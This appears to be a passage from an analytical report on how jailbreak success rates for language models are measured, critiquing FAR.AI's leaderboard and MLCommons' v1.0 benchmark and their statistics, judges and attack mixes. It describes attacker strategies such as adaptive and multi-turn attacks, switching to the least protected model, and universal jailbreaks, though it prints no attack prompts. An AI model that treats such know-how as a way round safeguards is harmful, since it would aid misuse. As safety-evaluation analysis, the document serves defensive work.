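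AI4I's conclusion that the best models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated attack needs stronger evidence than its tests provide. The tests did produce harmful answers from each model in every category of harm. But tree search, the most successful attack it ran in full, failed on more than 91% of requests against all three models, so someone with one particular request could not rely on that attack to get an answer.

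Showing that safeguards are falling behind requires comparable measurements of capability and protection at two dates, with attackers making a similar effort each time. The test must also be able to detect a change. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, or the newer Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but their static attacks were too weak to show whether protection had risen or fallen between those releases.

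A model may also score better on a test with static attacks because it is more capable, rather than because more work went into its safeguards. Conley and Chang cite a meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues, who found that scores on many safety benchmarks, including tests with static attacks, closely track general capability. Measures of robustness to adaptive attacks tracked it much less closely.

### What attackers do that an average ignores

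An average over attacks describes an attacker who picks a method without knowing which ones work, but real attackers drop methods that fail. In FAR.AI's test, the expert concentrated on a small set of effective building blocks and left out several that had little effect or lowered the success rate, while random search kept using those. The pooled rate has the same problem, and it is worse because a tester can lower the rate just by running a useless attack more often.

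Averages over people can also understate the risk from skilled attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of adaptive attacks on defences, points out that beginners and people submitting spam may account for most attempts in an open competition. If 100 people make the same number of attempts, and 95 succeed on 1% of theirs while five experts succeed on 60%, the average is about 4%. For a company worried about experts, the 60% rate is the relevant one.

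Attackers can also switch models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker will probably respond to one model's refusal by trying several others, until they give up, attract attention or find one that complies. On this view, protection depends mainly on the least protected capable models that attackers can access.

A simple calculation shows how badly a mean can describe this situation. Take again four models with success rates of 2%, 2%, 60% and 60% and a mean of 31%, and suppose they are equally capable. If the results are independent, an attacker who tries all four succeeds with probability

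1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.40 × 0.40) ≈ 85%.

The attacker's 85% chance of success would be lower if the models tend to fail on the same requests, but it cannot be below 60%. Making the two strong models perfect would reduce the chance only from 85% to 84%. Lowering the jailbreak success rate on each of the two weak models to 2% would reduce it to about 8%.

Attackers cannot always find and use the model with the weakest safeguards. That model may be unable to do the task, and each refused request may alert a provider. Some attackers have no choice of target, such as someone trying to make a particular bank's chatbot reveal how to defraud its customers. For them, the relevant figure is the jailbreak success rate for their particular target.

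When attackers can choose which model to use, FAR.AI's leaderboard probably understates the problem, because its first version leaves out open-weight models. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that his team tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. If all US developers adopted the best existing safeguards, he expects the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

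The number of harmful answers a service gives also depends on how many jailbreak attempts it receives. If a developer halved the success rate from 0.2% to 0.1% while attempts tripled from one million to three million, the number of harmful answers would rise from 2,000 to 3,000. Most outsiders don't know how many attempts a service receives. The total also doesn't show how many people got help, since one person running a program could account for most of it.

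The last objection is that studies use the same name for different quantities. Maple and colleagues, who built MLCommons' v1.0 benchmark, sometimes could not reproduce the success rates published by an attack's inventors, partly because the original studies defined success differently.

The v1.0 benchmark defines a successful attack in an unusual way. Its judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 on "legitimization" (how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable) and from 0 to 2 on "enablement" (how much practical help it gives). For most hazards, a 2 on either scale counts as unsafe. An answer that endorses a violent crime without explaining how to commit it therefore counts as a success for the attacker. FAR.AI's judge would not count it as a success, because it contains no usable instructions. Neither definition is wrong, but a 20% success rate means something different under each.

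### Where averages are good evidence

These objections are strongest against broad claims. Many testers only want to know something narrower, such as whether last week's update made their product easier to jailbreak. To find out, they can run the same requests, attacks and judge on both versions, as software engineers rerun tests after changing code.

A fixed protocol makes some errors harmless. If the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same for both versions, then

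observed change = (TPR − FPR) × true change.

If a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, a true rise of 10 points in the jailbreak success rate appears as 8.5 points. A poor judge with rates of 70% and 30% would still show a rise, but of only 4 points. The company would learn that the success rate had risen, though not exactly by how much.

This works only while the judge's error rates stay constant, and a change in how a model refuses can alter them. According to The Cognitive Revolution, OpenAI now trains models to give a safe partial answer instead of a flat refusal. If asked how to build explosives, such a model might list licensed pyrotechnicians and add a safety lecture. A judge that checks for a cooperative opening would count this as a jailbreak, so the update would appear to have weakened the safeguards. Checking a few dozen responses from each version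 by hand would reveal the mistake.

Running many attacks under one protocol also makes results from different studies easier to compare. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns published papers into working attacks and tests them on the same ten models. Its versions matched the success rates in the original papers under representative settings, and the strongest exceeded 90% on up to eight of the ten models. Maple and colleagues had more trouble reproducing published rates, but they used different models and a different standard of success. Together, these results suggest that many published rates can be reproduced but do not carry over to other conditions.

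Some gaps between models are also too large for domain weighting or judge errors to plausibly explain. In FAR.AI's expert-guided search, most of the attacks were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, and none were against Fable 5. No choice of weights for the five domains could reverse that order. Judge errors are also unlikely to explain it. In FAR.AI's check against human labels, the judge counted fewer than 5% of failures as successes for every model, and it missed 23% of successes for Grok 4.3 and 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It would have had to miss a far larger share of successes against Fable 5 to hide a weakness as large as Grok 4.5's. The results therefore firmly support the conclusion that Fable 5 resists FAR.AI's static attacks better than Grok 4.5 does, but they don't show how the two compare under other kinds of attack.

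### Can a cheap test predict a stronger one?

Averages would be even more useful if a quick automated test could predict what a skilled attacker would achieve. FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro offer some evidence that it could. Timm and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.93 between random and expert-guided success rates across ten model-domain pairs, but this measure compares the order of the results rather than their size.

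Even if the ten points were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.93 would run from roughly 0.7 to 0.98. They are not independent, because they come from only two models. If Grok's lowest domain rate were above Gemini's highest under both kinds of search, and the order of the domains within each model were random, the expected correlation would still be about 0.76. The real data do not fit this pattern exactly, since biology was the hardest domain for both models, but a difference between two models can produce much of a correlation like this.

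The two kinds of search also used the same building blocks, requests and judge. FAR.AI calculated the correlation only for the two models that its attacks could break, so it is not evidence about models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, on which neither search found a universal jailbreak but adaptive testers did.

Model rankings can change when the stronger test is of a different kind. In Cisco's data on nine of Conley and Chang's models, including those with the highest and lowest rates on each test, the Spearman correlation between single-turn and multi-turn success rates is only 0.40. Gemini 3 Pro ranked sixth-worst of the nine on single messages but second-worst in conversations. A quick test is therefore most useful when a model fails it, and a good result is a reason to test the model more extensively.

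### How benchmark builders defend the success rate

Chouldechova and colleagues disagree less with the builders of standard tests than it first appears. They rejected most comparisons of success rates in their 2024 workshop paper, but in the 2025 version they accept comparisons that meet two requirements, conceptual coherence and measurement validity, and a well-designed benchmark could meet both.

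Maple and colleagues give the fullest recent defence of success rates, although they respond to other critics and do not cite Chouldechova and colleagues. They accept that a success rate varies with chance and with the attack's settings, but keep it because it is widely used, is easy to interpret and allows comparison with earlier work. They try to limit its faults by testing every request with and without an attack, publishing the judge's error rates and grading each model relative to a fixed reference model. Relative grading is meant to cancel errors that the judge makes equally on all models.

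The paired design answers one complaint well, because it stops harmless or badly chosen requests from passing as successful jailbreaks. The appeal to earlier work is weaker. The same paper says that differences in requests, models and judges make published rates hard to compare across benchmarks, and it warns against comparing v1.0 with MLCommons' own v0.5. Relative grading also does not solve the problem of judges that treat models differently. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that their judge's errors may vary between models and attacks, and so may not cancel out.

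Nguyen and colleagues build on Chouldechova and colleagues' work but want to keep benchmarks. They argue that a single successful jailbreak cannot show how consistently an attack works or how much effort it takes, and that researchers need to know both when choosing attacks for a safety test or checking a defence. They want evaluation results to change when behaviour really changes and to stay stable when something irrelevant changes. This is a better standard than uniformity, since a laboratory can apply a bad judge uniformly to every model.

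### Nine things to find before using a figure

A reader can check most headline figures by looking up nine details. The table lists them for the main result of MLCommons' v1.0 benchmark, published in October 2026. Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average increase of 7.57 percentage points.

| Detail | Question for the reader | MLCommons v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
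| Denominator | Is it a share of requests or of responses? | Responses |
| Budget | How many attempts did each request get, and could the attacker adapt? | One message at a time, with no adaptation |
| Judge | How often is it wrong, on which responses and for which models? | Reported to flag 37.9% of safe responses and miss 16.4% of unsafe ones; no rates for separate models |
| Requests | Who chose them, how, and are they public? | 264 from a public set, 24 for each of 11 hazards |
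| Attack mix | Which attacks are included, and who tuned them? | 11 known attacks, tuned on three models; the benchmark keeps their identities secret |
| Weights | What counts most in the average? | Models and hazards count about equally |
| Target | Is it a bare model or a finished product? | Eight open-weight models on a hosting service; no closed products |
| Date | Which versions, and have they changed? | Released October 2026; developers cannot update copies people have downloaded |
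| Spread | How much do the results vary around the average? | About 21 points for three smaller models; negative for three of the five larger ones; no margins of error |

The last row rules out the most natural reading of the headline, that jailbreaks make a typical open-weight model about 8 points worse. If the three smaller models have a mean increase of 21 points and all eight have a mean of 7.57, the mean for the five larger models must be about

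(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5 ≈ −0.5.

The larger models were on average no worse under attack than without one, so the average of 7.57 is not a suitable figure for either size when choosing between a small model and a large one.

The judge's error rates raise a more serious problem. If it flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe, it would have reported an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% even for models that never gave an unsafe answer. The published rates are far below that, so this error rate cannot apply to the responses in the benchmark. Maple and colleagues measured it on 859 other responses, which came from only 15 requests and may have been harder to judge. Nine people labelled 40 of them, and a single person labelled each of the rest.

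Without suitable error rates for the judge, readers cannot correct the headline figures, and the judge's errors could account for the whole increase. Suppose 7% of responses were truly unsafe both with and without jailbreaks, and the judge caught 83.6% of those. It would report 11.08% without jailbreaks and 18.65% with them if it wrongly flagged about 5.6% of safe answers to plain requests and about 13.8% of safe answers to jailbreaks. Such a difference is plausible, since Maple and colleagues found that jailbreaks produce answers that are harder to judge.

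The same two explanations could account for the results for separate hazards. Without jailbreaks, unsafe rates ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes (three responses out of 192) to 20.31% for sexual content. With jailbreaks, the rates for all 11 hazards were between 14.78% and 22.66%. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks can overcome more refusals on the hazards that models refuse most often. But a judge that wrongly marked a similar share of jailbroken answers as unsafe on every topic would also bring the rates closer together.

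The 11.08% starting point depends partly on how the team chose requests. They kept requests that had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of 12 systems, then favoured those that most systems had handled safely. The figure therefore does not estimate how often models answer harmful requests in general. Some developers may also have trained their models on the public requests, which could make the models more likely to refuse the plain versions and make the increase look larger.

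The contrast between small and large models is better supported than the headline. A gap of more than 20 points is hard to explain by chance, and every model received the same requests. However, one of the three small models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was at an unfair disadvantage because the team used it both to tune the attacks and to write the prompts for one of them. Removing that attack would lower the eight-model average by less than 1.3 points, but it would not undo the effects of the tuning. The judge may also have scored small models' answers differently. The three small models probably lost more protection than the five large ones, but three models are too few to support a rule about size.

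The lower figure in v1.0 cannot show that safeguards have improved since v0.5, which reported an increase of 19.8 points for text systems a year earlier. MLCommons tested 39 models for v0.5 and used different requests, attacks and judging. The three small models in v1.0 came out close to the v0.5 average, so the fall could be due to the addition of large models that the attacks did not affect.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is one of the three larger models that gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. That is not enough to conclude that it resists jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues warn that a negative result can also mean that the model did not understand a disguised request, or that the judge did not understand a disguised answer. FAR.AI had already broken the model in May with a public prompt, which an attacker would use instead of the 11 attacks in the average.
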